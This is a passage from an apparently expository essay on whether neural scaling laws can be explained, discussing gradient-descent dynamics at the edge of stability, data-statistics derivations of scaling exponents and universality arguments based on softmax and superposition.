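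Siegel and Craver make the same distinction for gases. The gas law helps explain why Anna's balloon popped, but it doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact in mathematical form. Likewise, a scaling fit explains why one model has a lower loss than another under the same recipe, but not why loss falls as a power of size. So Cummins is right that scaling fits are effects that need explaining, but it doesn't follow that they explain nothing. How much they explain depends on whether they are true, and the uncertainty in their constants carries over to every explanation that uses them.

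Researchers who hope for a theory of deep learning accept that a scaling fit can both explain and need explaining. Simon and colleagues, who class scaling laws with Snell's law, expect a mature theory to begin from a basic description of how networks train. They think a theory may use assumptions about a network's performance for now, but that researchers should eventually explain these assumptions from first principles. Friedman's point about brute facts is no reason to stop earlier. Physicists may one day reach laws that have no explanation, but a network's loss results from a calculation that people designed, so the scaling exponents should have an explanation.

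## Why are the curves unexplained when the training equations are known?

Physicists had to infer their basic laws from observation. Newton worked out the law of gravitation from the motions of planets and falling bodies, and he had nowhere to look up the right answer. The basic law of a neural network's training is different, because engineers write it themselves. In its simplest form, called gradient descent, it is

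θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇ℓ(θ_old)

Here θ is the full list of the network's parameters, and ℓ is the training loss, the average error on the training data. The gradient, ∇ℓ, contains one number for each parameter, the rate at which the training loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The learning rate is η. If a parameter is 0.500, its gradient is 0.2 and η is 0.01, the new value is 0.498. The computer updates every parameter this way, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

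In practice, engineers train models with longer versions of the rule, but they chose every term in those too. Kaplan and colleagues trained most of their models with Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step using running averages of its past gradients. A standard run applied the rule 250,000 times, using a batch of about half a million tokens each time.

### Is the update rule the fundamental law?

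Cartwright's objection that the law of gravitation misstates the total force whenever other forces act doesn't apply to the update rule. Only the computer changes a network's parameters, and it follows the rule exactly, apart from rounding errors. Her doubt about whether component forces really add up doesn't apply either, because the gradient for a batch is the average of the gradients for its tokens, and the computer does add them. The rule's scope is also clear, since it holds for the largest language model just as it does for a network with two parameters.

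However, the rule implies very little by itself, just as Newton's second law, F = ma, does not determine a motion until the force is specified. In training, the gradient takes the place of the force, and it depends on the architecture and all the training text. Simon and colleagues therefore describe a learning system by four components: the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule, including the starting values of the parameters. A scaling fit also concerns text the network has not seen, so deriving one requires some description of how that text resembles the training text.

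The update rule is a good candidate for a fundamental law because it is exact, general and basic. But it counts as one in Cartwright's sense only if, together with the other components, it can explain why the reducible loss falls as a power of model size or the amount of data.

### Why running the rule is not enough

In one sense, everyone who trains a network derives its loss from the training rule. The computer starts with the architecture, the text and the initial parameters, applies the rule until training ends, and then calculates the loss on new text. On the covering-law account, this is close to a perfect explanation of that one loss, since the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them. But even a thousand runs would not show why the losses follow a power law. Researchers discover the curve by plotting the results, and the runs would still have been valid derivations if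 the losses had followed a different curve.

A simpler example comes from arithmetic, where the sums 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 are all perfect squares. Adding up the numbers proves each result but doesn't show why squares keep appearing. A drawing shows why, because a 3 by 3 square of dots becomes a 4 by 4 square when 7 dots are added along two sides, and each further border needs two more dots than the last. The drawing covers every case at once because it isolates the feature of the odd numbers that matters, which is that they go up by two. An explanation of scaling would similarly have to identify the few features of the network, the text and the training rule that determine the exponent, and show that the others make no difference.

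Such an explanation may not exist, since some long calculations may have no useful summary. Simon and colleagues take the predictability of the loss as strong evidence of a simple cause. Their inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because many unrelated effects can also add up to a smooth curve.

### Thermodynamics without statistical mechanics

Kaplan and colleagues closed their 2020 paper with a comparison to the ideal gas law,

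PV = nRT

which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, with R a constant. The law holds approximately for gases made of very different molecules. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that their fits were analogous, because the loss depended on a network's size but hardly on its shape. A network with 6 very wide layers, for example, came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. (By their own equation, though, closing a gap of 3 per cent would take about half as many parameters again.) They hoped that someone would find a theory from which the fits could be derived, "a 'statistical mechanics' underlying the 'thermodynamics' we have observed".

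Physicists already had Newton's laws of motion when they explained the gas law. They calculated the average force of a huge number of molecular collisions with the walls of a container, using an assumption about how the molecules' velocities are distributed, rather than following each molecule. In neural network training, the update rule corresponds to Newton's laws, but researchers don't yet know which averages to take or what to assume about the text. The gas law is also more general than the scaling fits, because the gas constant R is the same for every gas, whereas each training recipe needs its own constants.

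Kaplan and colleagues also hoped that a theory would show where the scaling laws stop working. They needed one because their own equations conflict at large enough scales. Given how little text they thought efficient training would need, their equation for compute gives a lower loss than their equation for data allows. The two curves cross at roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, so at least one must fail by that point, but the equations don't show which. They conjectured that the crossing, at a loss of about 1.7, might mark the point where a model has learned all the reliable information in its text. But the crossing depended on their advice to use most additional compute to train larger models, which later work overturned. A theory that explained the curves' slopes might have exposed the mistake earlier.

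### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues want to build the missing theory, which they call learning mechanics. They argue that the obstacle is complexity, because billions of parameters affect one another and nobody has found a simple description of the data. They don't think the obstacle is opacity, since researchers can record every parameter and gradient, repeat a run with a single change, and read every training example if they have access to the data.

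Besides starting from first principles, the theory should make quantitative predictions that experiments can check. It should describe the training process, the network's internal representations and its final parameters together, but leave out enough detail to be simple and illuminating. It should also be useful to engineers, for instance by greatly reducing the need for tuning, and the conditions under which it fails should be clear. They regard predicting the exponents in advance as the decisive test for theories of scaling, and no theory yet passes it across realistic settings.

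One of their methods, borrowed from physics, is to study infinitely large systems. If a network's layers become infinitely wide in one standard way, each parameter barely moves during training, and theorists can calculate what some of these networks will learn. But the internal representations barely change either, so the calculation misses much of what real networks do. The representations do change if the limit is taken another way, but the mathematics is harder. Theorists still can't use a network that is already infinite to learn how the loss depends on size. Simon and colleagues suggest that theorists may need to let size and data grow together to explain scaling.

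They also answer skeptics of the project, who object that capable researchers have failed for decades. They reply that deep learning's practical success is recent and has provided many new regularities to study, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They agree that language models are much more complicated than anything theorists can now solve, but point out that partial theories already help. For example, one theory of how the learning rate should change with a network's width lets developers tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one.

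Other critics say that the field needs a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both. They tell those who care only about a model's high-level behaviour that deep learning has its own physics, biology and psychology, and that all three deserve study. Some people expect AI to work out the theory first, while Simon and colleagues think that human scientists working with AI are more likely to do so. Both sides assume there is a theory to find.

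These replies show that a theory might be possible. Better evidence is that researchers have measured at least one regularity of training and then derived it from the update rule.

### The edge of stability

The regularity concerns sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives). Sharpness measures how strongly the training loss curves in the direction where it curves most. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with plain gradient descent, using the whole dataset at every step. The sharpness rose until it reached about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, then stayed at or just above that value. With a learning rate of 0.01, it levelled off near 200. From then on, the training loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods.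 When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through, the sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped at the new threshold of 300.

The number 2/η follows from the update rule. Suppose the training loss is a simple parabola, ½Sx², where x is the distance from the minimum and S is the sharpness. The gradient is Sx, so

x_new = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS) · x

If η is 0.01 and S is 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so the parameter jumps to the other side of the minimum and lands half as far from it. If S is 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and the jumps keep growing. The boundary is at S = 2/η. On a parabola, training diverges once S crosses this boundary, and it remained puzzling why real training did not.

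Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the answer in the way the curvature itself changes from place to place, which a parabola leaves out. Let x now be the displacement in the sharpest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Near the threshold, the update rule gives approximately

x_new ≈ −(1 + ηy) · x

y_new ≈ y + η · (α − βx²/2)

where α is the rate at which ordinary training increases the sharpness, and β measures how steeply the sharpness varies with the parameters. While x is small, the sharpness rises steadily. Once it passes the threshold, y is positive and x swings from side to side by growing amounts. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the swings push the network towards flatter regions and the sharpness falls. Then y becomes negative, the swings shrink and the cycle starts again. With a change of variables, a continuous version of these equations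 is the same as a standard model of predators and prey.

This derivation covers a single unstable direction, but real networks often have several at once, and their swings interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid the problem by averaging over the swings. With one unstable direction, the averaged path is

dθ/dt = −η · (∇ℓ + ½σ²∇S), where σ² = 2α/β

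The first term lowers the training loss and the second lowers the sharpness. The quantity σ² is the average squared size of the swings, set so that they lower the sharpness exactly as fast as it would otherwise rise. On several kinds of network, the equation and its general version closely predicted the path of the parameters, the size of the swings and the smoothed training loss. But the derivation is informal and assumes, based on observation, that the sharpness stays capped at 2/η. The predictions also get worse at large learning rates and after sudden loss spikes, which seem to be more common with the cross-entropy loss of language models.

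Language models are more complicated still, because developers train them on random batches with optimisers such as Adam. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, studied one with 150 million parameters. At ten points in training, they replaced the loss with a local quadratic approximation and continued training from there. Near the end of training, the approximation usually predicted the fall in the loss to within 10 per cent over most of the next tenth of the run, but early in training it failed almost at once. They also varied the learning rate and batch size, and concluded that training happens at an edge of stability whatever the batch size. With small batches, the randomness of the batches sets the stability limit.

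Cai, Huang and colleagues (*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, 2026) tested models with up to 787 million parameters and found that training occurred at the edge of stability in most cases, but not with small batches or very low learning rates. Meterez and colleagues object that tests like this one, which vary only the learning rate, cannot distinguish instability caused by large steps from instability caused by random batches. The theory for realistic training is therefore less settled than the theory for plain gradient descent.

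Even for plain gradient descent, theorists have explained why the sharpness stops rising but not why it rises. Damian and colleagues simply assume that α is positive. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that the rise has been proved for two-layer linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) solves a model of deeper linear networks in which uneven noise in the training labels increases the sharpness, but the model cannot explain why the sharpness levels off at 2/η.

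### What the scaling fits lack

The 2 in 2/η comes from a derivation, whereas researchers had to estimate the Chinchilla exponents from training runs. The derivation also shows how the threshold should change with the training recipe. Gradient descent is often run with momentum, which carries a fraction m of each step into the next. The same reasoning about a parabola then gives a threshold of (2 + 2m)/η, which is nearly twice the original value when m is 0.9. Cohen and colleagues trained networks with momentum in 2021 and found that the sharpness levelled off at the predicted thresholds. A scaling fit gives no such prediction for a new optimiser. The derivation also shows when the regularity should be absent, such as when the learning rate is so small that the sharpness never reaches the threshold.

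This success was possible because the threshold depends almost entirely on the update rule. Damian and colleagues describe self-stabilisation as a general property of gradient descent that would occur with many loss functions. But in the 2021 experiments, the rise in sharpness was smaller in wide networks, in shallow networks and on easy tasks, so explaining it requires taking account of the network and the data.

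Scaling exponents probably have more in common with the rise than with the threshold, since they too vary with the architecture and the data. Kaplan and colleagues found that part of the loss falls as a power of the number of training steps, and suggested that the exponent reflects how many directions have strong or weak curvature. Meterez and colleagues have since measured the distribution of curvature in their language model and found a long tail that follows a power law and is the same for every batch size they tried. If this tail explains the loss curve, theorists still have to explain why the tail has that shape. They cannot do so from the update rule alone, because the curvature comes from the network and the text.

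## Can the exponents be derived from the statistics of the data?

Several observations suggest that scaling exponents depend more on the data than on the network. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 for model size on text, whereas other researchers have found about 0.5 for image classifiers. On the same text, transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, improve at similar rates over a wide range of sizes, although their losses differ by a constant factor. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) found that changing the image dataset or adding noise to the images strongly affected the exponent, but merging the categories to be distinguished did not. If the data determine the exponent, theorists should be able to calculate it from measurements of the data.

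### Dimensions, spectra and skills

An early attempt used geometry. An image with a thousand pixels is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, but real images may vary in far fewer independent ways. The number of these ways, d, is the dimension of the data manifold, the surface on which the real images lie. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, suppose that a network with N parameters divides this surface into about N regions and fits a linear function in each. If each region has width s, then N is proportional to 1/s^d. A linear function misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s², and the reducible loss grows as the square of that error, or s⁴. Therefore

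reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

and the exponent for size is a = 4/d. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters, so data that vary in many ways give small exponents. Strictly, 4/d is a lower limit, because the loss can fall faster if the function has a simple structure.

Sharma and Kaplan recognised that the theory would be "tautological" for real data if they could only infer the dimension d from the exponent. They measured it separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in a trained network's internal representation. The theory worked well for small networks trained to imitate other networks, where 4/a closely matched the measured dimension. It did not work well for language, where an exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but they measured at least 90 in a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The theory's lower limit on the exponent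 allows this result, but it also allows almost any larger exponent. The gap is wider with the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.35, which is more suitable because it describes the reducible loss, as the theory does. It implies a dimension of only 11 or 12. Measurements of dimensions as high as 90 are also unreliable.

Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to the amount of data. With D training examples, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the exponent for data should also be inversely proportional to d. This prediction again held for networks that imitate other networks, but the relationship was "less clear" on standard image datasets.

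Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, started from correlations in the data instead. The eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix rank independent patterns by how much of the variation each accounts for. In a set of photographs and in Wikipedia text converted to lists of numbers, the eigenvalue of the i-th pattern fell roughly as 1/i^(1+a) over a few orders of magnitude. Their model passes the data through fixed random functions and learns only how to weight the results, which makes its loss possible to calculate. Roughly speaking, a model with N such functions captures the first N patterns and misses the rest, whose total is

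1/(N+1)^(1+a) + 1/(N+2)^(1+a) + … ∝ 1/N^a

so the data pass their exponent on to the loss. Maloney and colleagues sum this up as "power-law in, power-law out". Scaling stops once the model or the training set is larger than the number of patterns in the data. The main doubt is whether the result carries over to language models, which learn their features during training.

The same sum appears in a theory about skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks learn discrete skills, such as continuing a numbered list, in order of how often the skills are useful. Suppose that the k-th most common skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+a). A network that has learned the first n skills then has a reducible loss proportional to 1/n^a. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and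 the exponent for size is a. If a network also needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the rarest skill it can learn from D tokens is the one for which D/n^(1+a) equals that number. Hence n grows as D^(1/(1+a)), and the exponent for data is

b = a / (1 + a)

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 puzzles with these frequencies. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, but their average loss fell smoothly and roughly at the predicted rate. The test on language was much weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well, grouped those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways, and treated each cluster as a skill. Cluster size fell as rank to the power −1.24, while the model family's size exponent implied −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The clusters are therefore compatible with any size exponent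 from about 0.04 to 0.44, a range that includes both Kaplan and colleagues' value and Chinchilla's.

The relation between the two exponents is easier to test. Under the theory, the corrected Chinchilla exponent for size, 0.35, implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the corrected data exponent is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar error. The theory predicts the size exponent accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, which has the same formula as the data exponent. The loss on most tokens improves at several scales, so Michaud and colleagues consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a network learns comes in discrete pieces.

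### How far back can a model look?

None of these theories gave an accurate exponent for a language model from a property of its text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) does this for the data exponent. The derivation assumes a network large enough that only the amount of text limits the loss, and it uses two properties of the text.

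One is how quickly extra context makes the next token easier to predict. After "the", almost any noun could follow, but after "Lily threw the ball and the dog ran to fetch the" there are few good candidates. Let H_n be the average uncertainty about the next token for an ideal predictor that sees the previous n tokens. It is the conditional entropy of the text, and no model that sees only n tokens can have a lower loss. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it falls as

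H_n − H_∞ ∝ 1 / n^γ

where H_∞ is the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited context, and so corresponds to the irreducible loss. A larger γ means that the benefit of context comes sooner.

The other property is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. For any tokens u and v, let

C_uv(n) = P(u, with v n tokens later) − P(u) · P(v)

where P is the probability of finding the tokens in the text. The difference is zero if the presence of u makes v neither more nor less likely n tokens later. With the vocabulary of 8,192 tokens that Cagnetta and colleagues used, C(n) is a table of 67 million such differences. They summarise it by its largest singular value, written ‖C(n)‖, which measures the strongest pattern in the table, and assume that

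‖C(n)‖ ∝ 1 / n^β

A model can learn these correlations only from its training text, which is a finite sample. Chance makes the frequencies in a sample of D tokens differ from the true ones by an amount proportional to 1/√D, just as the share of heads in D tosses of a fair coin differs from one half. A correlation stands out from this noise only if

1 / n^β > c / √D

for some constant c. Solving for n gives the greatest distance at which the sample reveals a correlation,

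n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues call this the prediction time horizon, which can be thought of as the usable context. They measured a β of 0.88 on one set of texts. At that value, ten times as much text makes the usable context 3.7 times longer.

Suppose, finally, that the model learns to make nearly ideal use of every token within the usable context and gets nothing from tokens beyond it. Its loss is then about H_n at n = n*, and

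L − H_∞ ∝ 1 / (n*)^γ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

The data exponent is therefore γ/(2β). The 2 comes from the square root in the sampling noise, and the formula has no free constant to fit to the losses.

### Predicted and measured slopes

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They obtained β by counting pairs of tokens. They could not obtain γ by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so they used the losses of trained networks. The loss of a network that predicts from n tokens is never below H_n and approaches it as the training text grows. They trained a network on the largest sample and fitted γ to its losses at short context lengths, where more training text barely lowered the loss. Several kinds of network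 gave similar curves, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. This is good evidence that γ is a property of the text rather than of the network used to measure it.

They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of text and fitted a straight line to the lowest loss at each amount, on logarithmic axes. The uncertainties in the table are standard errors for the predictions and for γ and β, and 95 per cent confidence intervals for the measured exponents.

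| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (entropy and context length) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (correlation and distance) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, five smallest training sets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, eight smallest training sets | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured, twelve smallest training sets | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |

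The agreement is good, and better than any earlier theory achieved for language. But on TinyStories the measured exponent falls as larger training sets are included in the fit, until it barely overlaps with the prediction. This may be because the usable context is approaching the network's maximum context length, where Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail. The WikiText prediction is also fairly imprecise, mostly because β is uncertain. The two predictions differ by 0.044, only about one and a half times their combined standard error, so the results are weak evidence that the theory captures differences between bodies of text.

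Cagnetta and colleagues fitted γ and the learning curves to total losses, without subtracting an irreducible loss. This does not undermine the comparison in the table, because the theory equates the loss with H_n at n*, and subtracting the same constant from both would leave them equal. But 0.185 and 0.141 are not directly comparable with Chinchilla's data exponent of 0.37, which applies only to the reducible part of the loss.

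In a more demanding test, Cagnetta and colleagues measured a network's loss when predicting a token from the previous 1, 2, 3 or more tokens, and plotted the loss for each context length n against the amount of training text. The curves differ in height, and those for longer contexts keep falling until the network has had much more text. According to the theory, the curves should coincide if each loss is multiplied by n^γ and each amount of text is divided by n^(2β). For TinyStories, this means that a network needs about 130 times as much text to reach the same stage of learning with 16 tokens of context as with one.

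The curves collapsed onto one another on both sets of text. This supports the theory better than a single slope does, because a whole family of curves has to match with the same two numbers. The match became visibly worse when Cagnetta and colleagues moved β outside its margin of error. The one exception was a network modelled on Meta's Llama and trained on TinyStories, whose curves coincided best with β at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. Yet the slope of that network's total loss agreed with the prediction based on 0.88, whereas a β of 0.65 would imply an exponent of 0.25. Cagnetta and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy.

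### Short contexts and fast learning

Most of the networks had between 98 million and 600 million parameters, and even the largest training sets gave a usable context of only a few tens of tokens. Developers now train on trillions of tokens and use contexts of more than 100,000, and the theory may not extend that far. On WikiText, correlations fall at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at another rate beyond it, and Cagnetta and colleagues used only the first rate. By their formula, the data exponent should change once the usable context passes that distance, unless γ changes in proportion.

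The evidence about γ is better at long range. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) used existing models with up to 70 billion parameters to measure how much each doubling of the context reduces uncertainty about the text that follows. In long documents, this gain fell as a power of the context length over many orders of magnitude. Comparing context lengths with one another cancelled out the unknown H_∞. The result supports the assumption about H_n well beyond a few sentences, but the study did not test how correlations between pairs of tokens limit learning. It is also hard to know whether such a power law continues indefinitely. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) warns that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so the observed scaling might be an effect of limited length.

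The derivation depends just as much on the assumption that networks learn quickly within the usable context. Real networks also lose accuracy by using nearby tokens imperfectly. If that part of the loss falls as D^(−δ), the exponent of the total loss is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues estimated δ on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found it larger than 0.185 every time. They chose where each curve levels off to make the rest of the curve as straight as possible, and the estimates depend on that choice, so the results support the assumption but don't settle it.

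Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for methods with fixed features, such as the random functions in Maloney and colleagues' model. These would improve more slowly on the same text. So the statistics of the text determine the exponent only for networks that learn fast enough, and nobody has derived from the update rule which networks do. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that the fast learners form a universality class, a set of systems that differ in detail but share the same exponents. Some networks may also do better than γ/(2β). In simple artificial languages, convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, can learn faster than the formula predicts.

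### Does one power law explain another?

Cagnetta and colleagues derive a power law for the loss from two other power laws, one for entropy and one for correlations. The usable context is a power of D and the loss is a power of the usable context, so the loss is a power of D. The derivation therefore explains the value of the data exponent but assumes the power-law form. Brill (2024) makes the same objection to the earlier theories in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*. Those theories show that data with a power-law structure can produce scaling laws, but they don't explain why such different kinds of data should have that structure.

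Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, traces the assumption back to Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. Under Heaps' law, the number of different words grows as a power of the text's length, but more slowly than the length itself. Under Hilberg's hypothesis, the total uncertainty of a passage includes a part that grows in a similar way, which is closely related to the assumption that H_n falls as a power of n. Dębowski proves that, under stated conditions, Zipf's law implies Heaps' law, Heaps' law implies Hilberg's hypothesis, and Hilberg's hypothesis implies a limit on how fast a model's loss can fall.

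The reasoning is easiest to follow in an artificial source of text for which all the laws hold. Each token states one fact from an endless list, such as whether the 57th coin in a row shows heads. Common facts soon become familiar, but rare ones keep appearing for the first time, and nobody can predict a fact before seeing it. The reducible loss comes from facts missing from the training text. It falls as fewer such facts remain, much as it falls with fewer unlearned skills in Michaud and colleagues' theory.

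Dębowski points out that estimates of the exponents vary hugely between studies, and sometimes within one, and concludes that theory "probably cannot fully explain the diversity of empirically obtained parameter values". In the simplest version of the theory, a Hilberg exponent of about 0.8, estimated from large bodies of text, would give neural scaling exponents of 0.20 for data and 0.25 for size. Kaplan and colleagues found lower values, 0.095 and 0.076, while the corrected Chinchilla values are higher, at 0.37 and 0.35.

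Part of this spread comes from fitting errors, which a derivation should not have to reproduce, but some of it seems real. The network that gains parameters during training has a different exponent from a standard network trained on the same text, and no statistic of the text can explain that difference. A theory based on data alone can at most predict the exponent shared by a class of well-trained networks.

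If scaling is derived from Hilberg's hypothesis, Dębowski writes, "the burden of explanations shifts" to why the hypothesis should hold. This can still be progress, even when the explanation starts from another power law. Kepler found that a planet's year grows as the 3/2 power of its average distance from the sun, and Newton derived this from a force that falls as the second power of distance. But Newton's law has the same exponent everywhere, whereas researchers have to measure γ and β separately for each body of text.

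Friedman's test, which counts how many facts we must accept without explanation, gives a mixed result. If the aim is to explain a single learning curve, the theory replaces one measured exponent with two, so it does not reduce the count. It does better across the curves for different context lengths and several kinds of network, because the same two exponents apply to nearly all of them. The theory also shows what the exponent depends on, which a scaling fit cannot do. If the correlations in a text faded more slowly with distance while γ stayed the same, the usable context would grow faster and so would the benefit of more data. Because Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β instead of deriving them, the agreement supports the relation between the three exponents and the mechanism behind it, but is not evidence for any account of why language has these statistics.

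Researchers have begun to offer such accounts. Lufkin and colleagues show that a power law follows if the benefit of context has no characteristic length, meaning that stretching all distances by some factor changes every gain in the same proportion. Apart from a logarithm, which is the limiting case, no other form has this property. This explains the form of the law, but not why language looks alike at every length, and the exponent still has to be measured. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, starts from grammars with randomly weighted rules. Typical languages generated by these grammars obey versions of Zipf's and Heaps' laws, and with some further assumptions the theory also accounts for how uncertainty falls with context. De Giuli applies the theory to real languages by estimating the grammar's parameters from their word statistics.

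Brill's model relies less on measurement. It treats possible inputs as points on a grid and links neighbouring points at random, with a link meaning that the same rule works for both. Near a critical density of links, the linked points form clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and each cluster acts like one of Michaud and colleagues' skills. Well above that density, a single cluster dominates and the manifold theory applies. For data with many dimensions, the model gives a size exponent of 1 in the critical case if the network learns each cluster quickly. That is far above any value for language, though Brill leaves open how the model's measure of size relates to the number of parameters.

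All these accounts assume that the power law in the loss comes from structure in the data, but this cannot be the only source. Cagnetta and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found power-law scaling in networks trained on random walks, where the data had no explicit power-law structure.

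## Can the exponents be derived from general features of networks and training?

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers on random walks simple enough to check for hidden power laws. Their graph had 8,192 points and about 53,000 links between randomly chosen pairs. Each walk starts at one point and repeatedly follows a link chosen with equal probability from those at the current point. The points visited become the tokens of the training text, and a two-layer transformer learns to predict the next one. Each point has about 13 links, with little variation, and correlations between steps fade exponentially. Nothing in this data follows a power law, yet the reducible loss fell as a power of both model size and the amount of data. Power laws fitted the losses better than exponential curves, with mean squared errors about 7 times smaller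 for model size and 24 times smaller for data.

The power law in the amount of data, D, has a partial explanation. One can learn the walk by counting how often each point follows each other point, and sampling errors in the counts then give a reducible loss proportional to 1/D. The transformers' reducible loss fell more slowly, with an exponent of 0.75. Counting does not explain the power law in model size.

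Liu and Gore hold that the exponents of current language models come from generic features of networks and training, while the data mainly affect the coefficients. They place these models in one universality class, the physics term for a group of systems that share exponents despite differing in their details. Fluids and magnets, for example, can share exponents near the temperatures at which they change state. Physicists explain this with the renormalization group, a procedure that repeatedly averages out a system's finest details and rescales what remains. Details whose effects shrink with each repetition cannot change the exponents.

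Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, apply this procedure to weakly nonlinear networks and find a form of universality when data is plentiful. But they assume data with a power-law structure, and point out that nobody has a precise notion of "scale" for data or networks. Liu and Gore instead use three mechanisms, one each for training time, width and depth. They present universality as a hypothesis that needs further verification, but argue that its consequences are worth exploring in the meantime.

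### Training time and the softmax function

The softmax function turns the scores, y, from a language model's last layer into probabilities:

p_i = e^(y_i) / (e^(y_1) + e^(y_2) + …)

To give one token a probability close to 1, the network must raise that token's score well above the others. Text often requires this because only a few tokens can sensibly come next. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, studied this process in a one-layer network that learns to imitate another. Let s be the spread (standard deviation) of the learner's scores and s* the larger spread it has to match. They assume that the learner soon gets the pattern of scores right and then only has to increase s.

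When s is large but still far below s*, the reducible loss is approximately k/s, where k is a constant. Nearly all of it comes from cases where the two highest scores almost tie, and doubling the spread makes near-ties half as common. The slope of k/s is −k/s², so gradient descent increases s at a rate

ds/dτ ∝ 1/s²

where τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. Hence s³ grows in proportion to τ, s grows as τ^(1/3), and

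reducible loss ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Training must last eight times as long to halve this part of the loss. The further apart the scores already are, the less the network gains from separating them more, whatever the text is about. In simulations, the loss fell roughly exponentially when the target probabilities were nearly equal and as a power law when they were sharply peaked.

It is less clear whether language models meet the conditions of the derivation. Liu and colleagues estimate that the peaked regime begins at a spread of about 4.6 and that text requires a spread of at least 6.9. This leaves little room for s to be large yet far below s*, although the estimate is rough because it treats the scores as independent and uses only the average unpredictability of text. They also measured the spread in Pythia, a set of open language models with published copies from many stages of training. The spread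 grew roughly as τ^(1/3) at first and then stopped growing, but the loss kept falling at the same rate. They attribute the later fall to changes in the pattern of scores, but offer only an informal argument for why these changes should give the same exponent.

When a model reads its text only once, each step uses new text, so the amount of data D is roughly proportional to the time τ if learning rates and batch sizes are comparable. The data exponent is then also one third for any text, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues' γ/(2β) varies between bodies of text.

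### Width and depth

A network's width, m, is the number of values it uses to represent a token at each layer. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) considers models that have widths of at most a few thousand but must represent more than 50,000 tokens, as well as more abstract features. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another, so the features must share dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The squares of the m components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so they average 1/m, and so does the squared overlap between two random directions. Overlap makes features interfere with one another. The resulting loss is proportional to the squared overlap, so it falls as 1/m.

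Liu and colleagues tested this in a small network that compresses and reconstructs artificial data, in which the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^p. When the network stored only the most common features, the loss exponent was about p − 1, so the data determined it, as in the theory of skills. When the network stored nearly all the features with some overlap, the exponent stayed close to 1 until p reached about 1.5 and then rose as 2(p − 1). For tokens in text, p is about 1, well inside the range where p should not affect the exponent. In four families of open language models, the squared overlaps between token vectors fell roughly as 1/m, and the fitted exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04, which is close to 1 but more than two standard errors below it.

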